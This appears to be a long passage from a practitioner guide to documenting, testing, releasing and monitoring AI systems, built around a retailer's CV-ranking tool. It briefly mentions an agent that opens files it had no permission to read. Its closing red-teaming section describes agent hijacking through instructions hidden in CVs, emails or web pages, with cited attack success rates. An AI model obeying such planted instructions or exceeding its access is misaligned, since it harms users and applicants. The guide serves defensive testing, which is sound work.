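- Every input is legitimate. One published model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. The agency's files might similarly include the date on which it found someone a job, which no new applicant would have.
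- The test data comes from the population that the claim is about. People who apply through an agency may differ from those who apply directly, so the retailer should test on its own recent applicants, and none of them should predate the training data.

Each argument depends on knowing where the data came from. The engineer can't keep variations of the same CV together without a record of which CV each one came from, and the agency may be the only one that knows what a column in its files means.

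As a test, Kapoor and Narayanan examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had reported that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. None of these results held up, because of leakage. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, but they conclude that info sheets would have made each one detectable. However, they already knew what to look for when they did this analysis. They also warn that a false entry can reassure reviewers, who need the code and data to check it, and that people with little expertise may miss subtle cases of leakage.

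They designed the info sheet for scientists and note that companies often look for leakage by trying a model on a small scale. Such a trial would help the retailer less than most companies, because the retailer learns little about the applicants the tool ranks low. An info sheet would also cost less than a failed pilot.

### What engineers do with the documents

Boyd (2020), in the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet helps engineers notice ethical problems. The experiment also appeared as a paper in 2021. Boyd recruited 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it and gave them a brief from a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces in its shops, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each participant received 171 photos, which Boyd had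 selected so that 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random. Participants spent about 25 minutes planning what to do while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, and asked directly about ethical or legal problems only at the end.

Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 15% of the time. Only four of the seven were looking at the datasheet when they first raised a problem. One person with a datasheet never opened it, and didn't mention an ethical problem even when asked directly.

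The recordings are more persuasive than the count. One participant joked through most of the datasheet that none of it mattered for the task, but began to feel "uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the dataset's effect on the people in the photos. Another realised that GitHub, which hosts the collection, keeps earlier versions of files, so a photo that somebody had asked to remove would still be there.

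Boyd's datasheet stated plainly that the photos came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them had not necessarily consented. A company's own datasheet might be less candid. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when people were already thinking about race and policing. Participants made few decisions in the time they had, so the experiment mostly tested whether they noticed a problem, which is easier than persuading a client to pay for new photos.

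Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers, and had each of them answer the datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently used. Participants thought documentation was useful, for instance for introducing a new colleague to a dataset. But they thought more about whether a dataset was approved for a given use than about whether anyone should use it. They did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though the questions cover consent, pay and demographic groups. When they didn't know an answer, they typically didn't ask a colleague, which is a good reason to assign each question to a named person.

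Heger and colleagues acknowledge that this wasn't a fair trial of datasheets. They gave participants the full list of questions in a Word document, without the advice on when to answer each one, and most people would find that tedious. Still, the result suggests that the benefit Boyd found depends on datasheet authors understanding what a reader needs to know.

The participants wanted software to fill in as much as possible, whereas Gebru and colleagues oppose automation because they want people to reflect on their answers. It would be sensible to let software count the CVs, record the dates and list the missing values. The recruiters' manager and the lawyer would then have more time for the questions about labelling and consent, where a wrong answer matters most.

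### Licences on borrowed data

Few teams collect all their training data themselves, so most rely on other people's records. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which reported that the documentation of public datasets is "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

Dataset licences are often missing or wrong. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets by tracing them back to their creators. For licences on popular hosting sites, the group reported omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. Someone who combines several datasets and uploads the result can easily attach a licence that one of the original creators never granted.

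The licence shown on a download page may be wrong, so an engineer who copies it may fill in every field in the distribution section of a datasheet and still record the wrong terms. The number of completed fields is therefore a poor measure of documentation quality. It is safer to find the original release, save a dated copy of its terms and send any conflict to a lawyer. If nobody can trace the source, the honest entry is "unknown", and the product manager has to decide whether the product can do without the data.

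### What the law requires in December 2026

California and the European Union both require some AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Californian law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers who make generative AI systems publicly available to Californians. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post high-level summaries covering 12 categories of information for systems made available since January 2022. The categories include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model, for instance by further training, can also count as a developer.

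PPC Land, a marketing news site, lists three exemptions to the law: systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and systems for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. The law also covers older models no longer in regular use, so some developers have to describe data they collected before anyone required records.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. It argued that the law violates its right to free speech and would force it to reveal trade secrets, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) reports. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case. The judge thought xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure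 law* (2026). xAI appealed, and the appeal court heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so developers still have to comply.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a summary of their training content using a template that the European Commission released in July 2025. Providers describe their data by type of source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, scraped websites, users' data and synthetic data. For scraped content, they list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, while smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers also explain how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs. The duty has applied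 to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

Neither law gives individuals a simple way to find their work in the training data. Popular AI uses the example of an illustrator who suspects that Grok trained on a drawing. A Californian summary may reveal a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The European list is more precise because it names domains, but an illustrator's small personal site would probably fall outside the top 10% of domains.

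The retailer would not have to publish either kind of summary, because its tool only scores CVs. But if it used the tool to choose staff in the EU, the tool would count as high-risk. The Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems will require providers to manage their training data properly, covering where the data came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. The team could take much of this information from its datasheet. A public summary would not be detailed enough, because it would list only CVs from an agency and some websites.

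### Data too large to document item by item

A team cannot answer 50 questions about each of several billion web pages. Gebru and colleagues accept that many datasets are scraped and that their creators could not ask the people in the data for consent or demographic details. They also expect constantly changing data to need different questions, such as how many records arrive each second. Heger and colleagues found that engineers working with streams of data were unsure what counted as a dataset.

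A team can keep records by source. If it scrapes 10 million pages from 5,000 websites, it can keep a table of 5,000 rows, each with the site's address, the download dates, the terms in force then, any request not to scrape, and the filters that the engineers applied. The program that downloads the pages can fill in most of these fields. If a publisher objects, an engineer can remove the whole site. Gebru and colleagues also suggest using aggregate information where details of individuals are missing. For example, demographic details are not available for each employee in a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, but they are available for the workforce as a whole.

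Recording data by source works badly for websites where many people post. The website that supplied Boyd's photos listed who uploaded each picture and under which licence, but the people pictured were often not the uploaders. A team could know the domain, date and licence of every image without knowing whether the people shown had consented. For such sites, a team can exclude photos of people, or have reviewers check a sample to estimate how common the problem is.

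Automated lineage tracking records what happens to data after it arrives. The software gives each item an identifier and logs every step that copies, changes or combines it. *Data Quality Toolkit* (2021) describes software that builds a Data Readiness Report this way. An engineer can generate the report at any point, and it includes every operation up to then. If the identifiers carry over to synthetic versions, the retailer's engineer could search for one applicant and find the original CV, its five variations and the models trained on them. Tracking each item takes very little work, so this method suits large collections better than small ones, where setting up the software may take longer than keeping a spreadsheet.

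Lineage tracking can only start from what the team knows when the data enters the system. If the agency bought some of its CVs from another firm and kept no record of the purchase, the retailer's software will log every change to those files, but nobody will be able to identify their owners.

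## Measuring performance, approving release and monitoring use

Before releasing the tool trained on the retailer's 6,000 CVs, the team has to test it, because even a complete record of the CVs doesn't show whether the tool works. The team also has to compare the results with limits it set earlier and report them in a form other people can use. A manager can't make a good decision from an average that hides a problem. After release, someone has to watch for changes, and an operator needs to know how the tool performed initially to tell whether its performance has fallen.

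### Results for each group

Suppose the data scientist runs the tool on 1,000 CVs from recent applicants, which an experienced recruiter has also scored. The tool's scores are accurate for 95% of them, by the three-point margin the team chose earlier. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting such results separately for each group or condition. The tool is accurate for 96% of the 900 applicants with unbroken work histories but only 86% of the 100 who have taken career breaks. The overall figure (0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 86% = 95%) is only one point below the larger group's, but applicants with career breaks are 3.5 times as likely to get an inaccurate score (14% against 4%).

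An average can rise while a small group's results get worse. If retraining raised accuracy to 97% for the larger group and cut it to 81% for the smaller one, the average would rise to 95.4%, and a team that checked only the average would think it had improved the tool.

Accuracy by group is still a crude measure because it treats scores that are too high and too low alike. The 14 inaccurate scores don't hurt applicants with career breaks if they are all too high, but could keep those applicants from getting interviews if they are all too low. The data scientist should therefore also take the applicants the recruiter would have put in the top 20 and calculate the share in each group that the tool leaves out.

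Small test sets make results uncertain, especially for small groups. If a tool measures 86% accurate on 100 CVs, its true accuracy could easily be in the high seventies or low nineties. If ten of those CVs belong to people over 55 with career breaks, one error changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. The team can add CVs from small groups to the test set, then weight each group by its real size when calculating the average. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many CVs, so the product manager may have to decide which groups to pay for extra CVs from, starting with those in the impact assessment.

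Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) point out in *What's documented in AI?* that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be broken down by sex, race and age. They found that the test results AI developers publish for their models tended to cover the whole test set, without such a breakdown.

### Testing software from the outside

The engineer also needs to know how much irrelevant details affect a score. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) recommends measuring how sensitive a neural network's performance is to noise and other alterations in its input. The retailer's engineer could change only the font or the order of the sections in 200 CVs and compare the scores. Since five points separate the applicants in tenth and thirtieth place, a shift of three points could push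 somebody out of the top 20. The engineer should also make some changes that ought to affect the score, such as deleting a relevant qualification, because a tool that gave every CV a score of 50 would pass the first test.

If the retailer buys the program that extracts text from CVs, its engineers probably can't see the code. For software from a supplier, Lanus and colleagues list several black-box methods, in which a tester chooses inputs and checks the outputs without examining the code.

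Suppose an online form has an age field that should accept whole numbers from 18 to 75. In equivalence partitioning, the tester groups inputs that the software should treat alike and tries one from each group, such as 10, 40, 90 and the word "forty". In boundary value analysis, the tester tries values at and just outside the limits, which here are 17, 18, 75 and 76. Programmers often write "more than 18" when they mean "18 or more", a mistake that entering 18 would reveal but entering 40 would not.

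The other methods on the list suit software with more complicated behaviour:

- Decision tables set out combinations of conditions and the correct result for each. For example, a CV that is readable but in French should go to a recruiter.
- State transition testing checks what happens as circumstances change. If an applicant replaces a CV after the tool has scored it, the old score should disappear.
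- Use case testing follows a person through a whole task, such as a recruiter opening a vacancy, reading the top 20 CVs and inviting someone to an interview.
- Combinatorial testing looks for faults that appear only when certain properties occur together, such as a scanned CV with two columns.

Combinatorial testing can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Ten yes-or-no properties of a CV make 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen CVs cover every possible pair of values. Lanus and colleagues explain that the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of properties. However, a set that covers every pair can miss a fault that requires three properties at once, and when a test fails, the tester may not know which pair caused it.

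Narayanan and Schoeberl regard black-box testing as work for engineers. They may still need a recruiter to tell them what the correct result is.

These methods work best on ordinary software, where, for example, every age from 18 to 75 follows the same path through the code. A trained model may treat two similar CVs very differently. The problem is worse for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps and choose their own tools and sources as they go. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which hold less well for agents.

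In one scenario, an agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another, and moving a second unit away from the main force it protects an hour before that force is committed. A tester using equivalence partitioning could put both moves in the class "unit reassigned" and check only the maintenance unit's move, which is harmless.

An agent can also behave differently each time it runs, because each step depends on the previous one, so a small early difference can change all the later steps. Testers therefore have to repeat a task many times and report how much the results vary. They also need to examine the steps, since an agent could produce an excellent shortlist after opening files it had no permission to read. Richard and colleagues conclude that current methods can't support broad claims about how an agent will behave, but may support narrower ones, such as claims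 about a limited set of missions. They analyse published practice and don't test an agent. Their argument would apply equally to a recruitment agent that searched the web for information on each applicant.

### What goes on a model card

A model card is a short document that states a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Liang and colleagues report that cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, conventionally have seven sections. The table shows how the retailer might fill them in. The last column is a suggestion, based on who would know the answer.

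| Section | Possible entry for the ranking tool | Who could write it |
|---|---|---|
| How to start | Upload Word or PDF files in English; send scans to a recruiter | Engineer |
| Uses | Choosing which CVs to read for call-centre jobs in Britain, but not choosing people for redundancy | Product manager, lawyer |
| Training | 6,000 CVs, described in a separate datasheet; model type and settings | Data scientist |
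| Evaluation | Accuracy of 96% for unbroken work histories and 86% for career breaks, on 1,000 CVs | A tester who didn't build the model |
| Limitations | Less accurate for career breaks; nobody has tested it on translated CVs | Data scientist, user researcher, recruiters |
| Environmental impact | Estimated emissions from training | Engineer |
| Citation | Research paper on the underlying model | Data scientist |

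An internal study at Hugging Face found that uses and limitations were the hardest sections of a model card to write. A data scientist can copy the training settings from a file, but has to imagine how the model's output might be used, for example by a manager consulting old scores. Candour is another difficulty. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews in which developers were selective about the ethical issues they documented. Having a recruiter and a user researcher review the limitations section would make it harder for developers to leave out awkward issues.

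Software can fill in some sections of a model card. Liang and colleagues found that few cards covered environmental impact, and about 85% of those that did used text matching the templates of two automated model-building tools. A language model could draft the other sections, but someone would still have to measure accuracy for people with career breaks.

Cards for the most advanced models are no longer short. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a collection covering 28 of them, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, while the average card that Liang and colleagues studied had 191 words. A specialist may want that detail, but a recruiter needs half a page on what the tool is for and when not to trust it. The retailer's product manager could put this summary at the top of the card.

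### What developers disclose

Liang and colleagues examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a model card, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74% had a section on training, 17% on limitations and 15% on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. The researchers detected sections by searching for keywords, so these figures don't measure the sections' quality.

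They also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a sparse card or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads of these models rose moderately over the following three weeks compared with those of 92 similar models, so a developer who wants users has some reason to write a card. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone used the models more safely, and a card written in 40 minutes can only report tests that someone has already done.

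More recent figures for Hugging Face vary with the method. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards and found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics. Roughly 60% mentioned uses to avoid, and about 20% covered how to interpret the model's behaviour.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used software to look for information on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The software found training datasets for 39% of the models, technical limitations for 17% and safety risk assessments for 10%. Nearly every model had an entry in the description field, but all except 211 of these entries were placeholder text.

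The software found no statement of intended use for any of the models. This result must be wrong, because many model cards on Hugging Face have a section on uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the software may fail to extract some information, so their figures probably understate what a patient reader could find. The figures still matter to a company that relies on such software to check hundreds of models.

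*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a separate scorecard for the largest developers. This third edition, published in December 2025, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Meta fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the index, *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

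Scores fell partly because the test became harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new, and the researchers made others stricter. Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts in. Seven companies submitted their own reports, half as many as the year before, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. But some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

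The individual indicators are more useful to a team choosing a supplier. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model can do, but only four tested its risks before release and published the results when they released it. Three reported how well their safeguards worked. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, so buyers can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorized test material. The index measures only disclosure, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean its model is safer than the others.

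### Deciding whether to release

A release criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that a system must reach before release. Lanus and colleagues build on the V-model, a standard way of organising engineering projects in which engineers design a system's tests while writing its requirements, but run them much later. Setting the minimum this early prevents teams from adjusting it to suit the results. For example, a team that has already seen a result of 86% may start to feel that 85% is acceptable.

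Suppose the retailer's team had set four criteria before training the tool.

| Release criterion | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% of scores are accurate in every group, with at least 400 CVs tested per group | 86% for career breaks, from 100 CVs | No |
| Accuracy differs by no more than five points between groups | Ten points | No |
| Changing the layout moves the score by no more than one point for 95% of CVs | 97% of CVs | Yes |
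| Every unreadable CV goes to a recruiter | 40 out of 40 | Yes |

The tool missed two criteria, so the team shouldn't release it as planned. The team could collect more CVs with career breaks, retrain the tool and test it again. The second test needs CVs that the team hasn't used before, because if the team keeps adjusting the tool to the same 1,000 CVs, it will eventually pass just by fitting those CVs.

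Another option is to narrow the tool's use so that all CVs with career breaks go to recruiters unscored. With 400 applicants per vacancy, recruiters would read about 40 CVs on top of the 20 they already planned to read, still far fewer than 400. A lawyer should check whether the law allows treating these applicants differently.

The retailer could also grant an exception. Whoever grants it should record the reason, how the retailer will limit the harm and when the exception ends. If the retailer quietly lowered the requirement from 90% to 85% instead, the same release would go ahead with no record that anyone had accepted the risk.

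Richard and colleagues separate three jobs that small teams often combine. Testing produces data, and evaluation compares the data with the criteria. A decision-maker, usually from outside the testing organisation, then weighs the evaluation against need, cost and schedule to decide whether to put the system into use. At the retailer, the data scientist could sign the test results and the product manager could request the release. Approval should then come from someone who won't be blamed for a late launch, such as one of the reviewers who approved the impact assessment.

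That person needs more than a table of results. Richard and colleagues recommend an assurance case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. The retailer might claim that the tool scores call-centre applicants accurately throughout Britain, and offer the 1,000 test CVs as evidence. It then has to argue that those 1,000 people resemble future applicants. If they all applied in just two regions, the argument fails even if every number in the table is correct. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weakest part of an assurance case for agents, because agents may behave differently in use than they do under test.

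Many companies release a system in stages so that mistakes affect fewer people. Google's account in the 2025 index is one of the clearer published examples. Google may start with internal tests, then give the model to trusted outside testers, and then to a small share of its users. It may also add countries and languages in phases, and it does further testing before releasing a product to people under 18. In this account, Google doesn't specify who approves each move or which results would prevent it, and the qualifiers "may" and "as appropriate" allow it to skip a stage. Only seven of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their release stages. Seven also disclosed risk thresholds, such as a level of risk at which they would not release a model.

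For the retailer, the most valuable stage would come before the pilot in Leeds. The tool could score every CV for a few vacancies while recruiters reviewed all the same CVs without seeing the scores. The team would then learn which good applicants the tool would have excluded, which is much harder to find out once recruiters start relying on the scores.

### Rolling back a release

Rolling back means returning to an earlier version when a new one causes trouble. The engineer keeps the old model, its settings and the surrounding software, and practises the switch before anyone needs it. The first release has no earlier version, so the retailer would return to reading CVs in order of arrival, which requires recruiters to have kept that process working.

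Restoring the previous version of the software doesn't undo decisions based on the faulty version's scores. If the team discovers in May that an update in April lowered the scores of everyone with a two-column CV, it has to find those applicants and have a recruiter read their CVs. The engineer can find them only if the system stored the version number with each score. Some of the jobs will already have gone to other people, which is a good reason to check a new version closely in its first few days.

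Agents that store a memory of earlier work are harder to roll back. An engineer who reinstalls last month's model but keeps the agent's current memory will get a combination that nobody has tested. The engineer therefore also has to save copies of the memory and decide how much recent work to lose when restoring one.

Most of this work is familiar to people who run ordinary software. Crichton and colleagues recommend building on an organisation's existing software processes where possible, because AI models are still software systems.

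### Monitoring and user reports

Monitoring starts with a log, in which the retailer's system could record each CV's time, model version, score and rank, any error, and whether a recruiter opened the file. The log can refer to the CV instead of containing it, which makes it easier to delete an applicant's data on request. The team also decides in advance how it will respond to certain results. These thresholds are invented, but they show the detail a team needs.

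| What the team tracks | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| CVs that the software can't read | More than 2% in a day | The engineer on call investigates the same day |
| Average score for applicants with career breaks | Falls by three points in a month | The data scientist repeats the tests by group |
| Random CVs from outside the top 20 that recruiters would have interviewed | More than five in the last 100 | The product manager suspends the tool until the team has reviewed it |
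| Reports that someone saw another person's data | One | The engineer on call switches the tool off immediately |

The third row relies on recruiters reading ten random CVs for each vacancy, as planned. After ten vacancies they will have read 100. If five of those applicants deserved an interview, the tool is probably missing about 19 good applicants per vacancy, or 5% of the 380 outside the top 20. Without the random sample, the log could show no sign of this problem.

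A threshold that is too strict causes false alarms. An engineer who gets ten of them a week will start to ignore them, so the team should review the thresholds after the first month.

Users notice problems that the team didn't think to log. Recruiters could have a button beside each score for reporting a strange result. Applicants never see the scores, so they need a separate way to question a rejection, which the retailer could include in the rejection email. Someone also has to read the reports, group similar ones and tell the people who complained what happened.

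Leading AI companies disclose little about monitoring after release. The 2025 index has seven indicators for it, including whether a company discloses misuse incidents and summarises users' feedback. The companies met 43% of these indicators on average, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none. Companies may do more monitoring than they disclose.

The retailer recruits during office hours, so one engineer and a deputy could take turns on call. A chatbot that gives medical advice at night needs someone awake to respond. In either case, the person on call must be allowed to switch the system off without first finding a manager. The retailer had already given the head of recruitment that power, but he or she may be on holiday when an update goes wrong.

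Users should know when a system gets worse. Narayanan and Schoeberl cite Carol Smith's framework, *Designing Trustworthy AI* (2019), for this advice, and following it takes both an engineer and a designer. At the retailer, the engineer would write the code that detects unreadable CVs and shows the recruiter a notice. Without a designer, the notice might read "Parser error: 12 files". A designer could change it to "The tool could not read 12 CVs. Please read them yourself", and place it above the ranking instead of in a menu.

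The designer should then watch a few recruiters use the screen. If they close the notice without opening the 12 CVs, the engineer may have to put those CVs at the top of the list. If the scores themselves have become unreliable, hiding them is safer than displaying them with a warning, because a busy recruiter will probably use them despite the warning.

### When the model changes after testing

The results on a model card apply to one version, tested on a certain date. If a supplier hosts the language model behind the retailer's tool, the supplier may update it even when the retailer changes nothing. All 13 companies in the 2025 index publish a change log, which helps customers see what has changed. But Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI don't disclose a protocol for numbering and retiring versions. Wan and colleagues warn that customers of these six companies may struggle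 to make sure they are using the right version.

Even a newly published model card from the supplier may not accurately predict how the model will perform at the retailer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claim and what users get in independent deployments. The retailer therefore has to test the supplier's model on its own CVs before buying it and again after each update.

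The engineer can automate part of this by scoring the same 200 CVs every night and comparing the results with the previous night's. Scores from a language model can vary a little even when nothing has changed, so the engineer should first run the set several times on one version to measure the normal variation. A larger shift would suggest that the supplier has altered something. This check won't detect a change in the applicants. If half of them start writing their CVs with the same chatbot, the 200 old CVs will score as before, even though the tool can no longer tell new applicants apart. The random CVs from outside the top 20 are more likely to reveal that problem.

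An AI system's behavior can change without a new software version. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that tracks ships and passes its picture of the sea from one officer on watch to the next. It stores its own guesses alongside observations without marking which is which. After a few weeks, this memory affects what the agent does, though it didn't exist when the testers examined the system. Because the software is the same, the usual rules don't call for a new test. Clearing the memory would restore the condition the testers approved, but the officers need the agent to remember.

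Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an owner and setting conditions under which it expires. On the retailer's card, the results could expire after six months, or sooner if the supplier updated the model, an engineer rewrote its instructions, or recruiters began using the tool for warehouse jobs. A named data scientist would then repeat the tests, and the tool would lose its approval if nobody did so by the deadline. Lanus and colleagues similarly add a phase to the V-model in which testing continues for as long as the system is in use and engineers apply what they learn to the next version.

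The retailer can also write some protection into its contract, such as 60 days' notice of any update and access to the old version during that time. It should agree on this before signing, because once the supplier shuts down the old version, the only fallback is to have a recruiter review the 400 CVs by hand.

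## Adversarial stress testing

The retailer has so far tested the tool on CVs from ordinary applicants, most of whom were not trying to fool it. Adversarial stress testing, which practitioners often call red teaming, means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that the team can find weaknesses before others do. It can reveal failures that are rare in ordinary use but easy to cause on purpose.

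### From war games to AI agents

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the idea behind red teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for people who modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, while a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists later adopted "red teaming" for studying a system as an attacker would.

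Machine learning researchers were already testing models on difficult cases, and some began to create such cases themselves. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2024) mentions photos of pandas that a model mistook for gibbons after researchers altered them too slightly for a person to notice.

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018 to look for conventional security flaws and test models with altered inputs, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). As the company added chatbots to its products, the team also did more testing for harmful content, such as hate speech. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

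Agents have added another kind of failure because they act on what they read. An attacker can place instructions in an email, a web page or a file, and the agent may follow them instead of doing what its user asked. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, calls this agent hijacking.

### The steps and who does them

Suppose the retailer wants to replace its ranking tool with an agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and emails interview invitations. An applicant could hide instructions for the agent in a CV. Japan AISI divides a red teaming exercise into 15 steps, from deciding to hold one to checking on the repairs. The table condenses these steps into seven and adapts the guide's roles to the retailer's staff.

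| Step | Example at the retailer | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose harms and imagined attackers | A dishonest applicant gets an undeserved interview; the agent sends one person's details to another | Security specialist, product manager, recruiters, lawyer |
| Set scope and access | A copy of the system with invented applicants | Security specialist and product manager; engineers build the copy |
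| Write or generate attempts | 400 CVs that try to redirect the agent | Security specialists and outside testers; engineers run automated tools |
| Judge outputs | Check whom the agent emailed and what it sent | Engineers; recruiters review doubtful rankings |
| Rank findings | A leak of home addresses comes before a badly worded invitation | Product manager, with the lawyer and data scientist |
| Fix | The agent may write only to the address on the application form | Engineers; the product manager assigns the work |
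| Retest | Repeat the 400 attempts and add new ones | Testers who did not write the fix |

Japan AISI puts an attack planner in charge of the attacks. The planner must be independent of the manager responsible for the system, but the manager takes part throughout because the planner needs to know how the system works and how a failure would affect the business.

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a potential real-world harm and working back to the ways someone could cause it. Testers who start with a favourite technique may find a weakness that doesn't matter in practice. The system's abilities also limit which attacks are worth testing. If a small model can't read encoded text, testing it with encoded requests is probably a waste of time.

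Testers can also play users who aren't attackers. At Microsoft, they have played users in distress, such as someone grieving, to see how a chatbot responds. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker has worked to obtain it.

A lawyer or policy specialist should also check that each request on the list is harmful before testing starts, because a model gets a worse safety score for helpfully answering any harmless ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Another prompt in the set asked for tips on using adult dating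 apps.

**Scope and access.** In black-box testing, testers have only the access an outside attacker would have. In white-box testing, they can also see the design, which helps them find weaknesses faster. The retailer could run both kinds of test on its own code, but usually only black-box tests on a language model it rents.

What testers learn also depends on which version they test. Ahmad and colleagues explain that testing an early model without safeguards can reveal its capabilities, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product is ready. A nearly finished version gives a better picture of what users will get. Testing after release is the most realistic, but by then the public is already using the system.

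Testing a live system can slow it down, set off security alarms or, if the system learns from its users, spoil its training data. Japan AISI therefore suggests considering testing a separate copy, but warns that the results may differ from those on the live system. It also advises the team to agree beforehand when to stop and whom to tell about an urgent flaw. The security staff need to know about the test and still be ready for a real attack during it.

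**Attempts.** The planner can try a broad range of known attack techniques on the model, then adapt the ones that work to the whole system, which avoids repeating the same groundwork for every scenario. OpenAI lets some testers explore freely and assigns others fixed topics. Outside testers can bring specialist knowledge and have less of a stake in the result, but they may see confidential material. Japan AISI recommends a contract that covers secrecy, security measures and a ban on subcontracting.

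Testers usually record each input and output, the type of problem, how serious it is and why they think so. An engineer may be unable to reproduce the failure without the exact input.

The ranking of an attack depends on how much damage it could do as well as how often it works. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, five hijacking tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. Stealing the files succeeded less often than that but would do far more damage than sending the email.

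At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams get the resources to fix them. In one case, testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated component that might have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product team updated the component and isolated it from the network. The flaw was in ordinary software, so a test of the AI model alone would have missed it.

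Microsoft repeated rounds of attack and repair while developing its Phi-3 language models. A repair can cause new problems. For example, if the retailer's engineer blocked every CV containing the word "instructions", the agent would reject honest applicants who had written instruction manuals.

Ahmad and colleagues describe turning testers' findings into automated tests that a company can run on later versions. These catch old faults that return, but passing them doesn't show that a system can withstand new attacks. When CAISI tested an agent built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing hijacking attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on some of the tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model is now old, but a team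 that retests any model only with last year's attacks could also overestimate its resistance.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure the team is testing for. If 12 of the retailer's 400 CVs make the agent send an email it shouldn't, the rate is 3%. With only 400 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.7% to 5.2%.

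An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. At the ends of the interval, it is about 58% and 93%. The retailer could therefore reduce the risk by limiting how many applications one person can submit, even if it can't improve the model.

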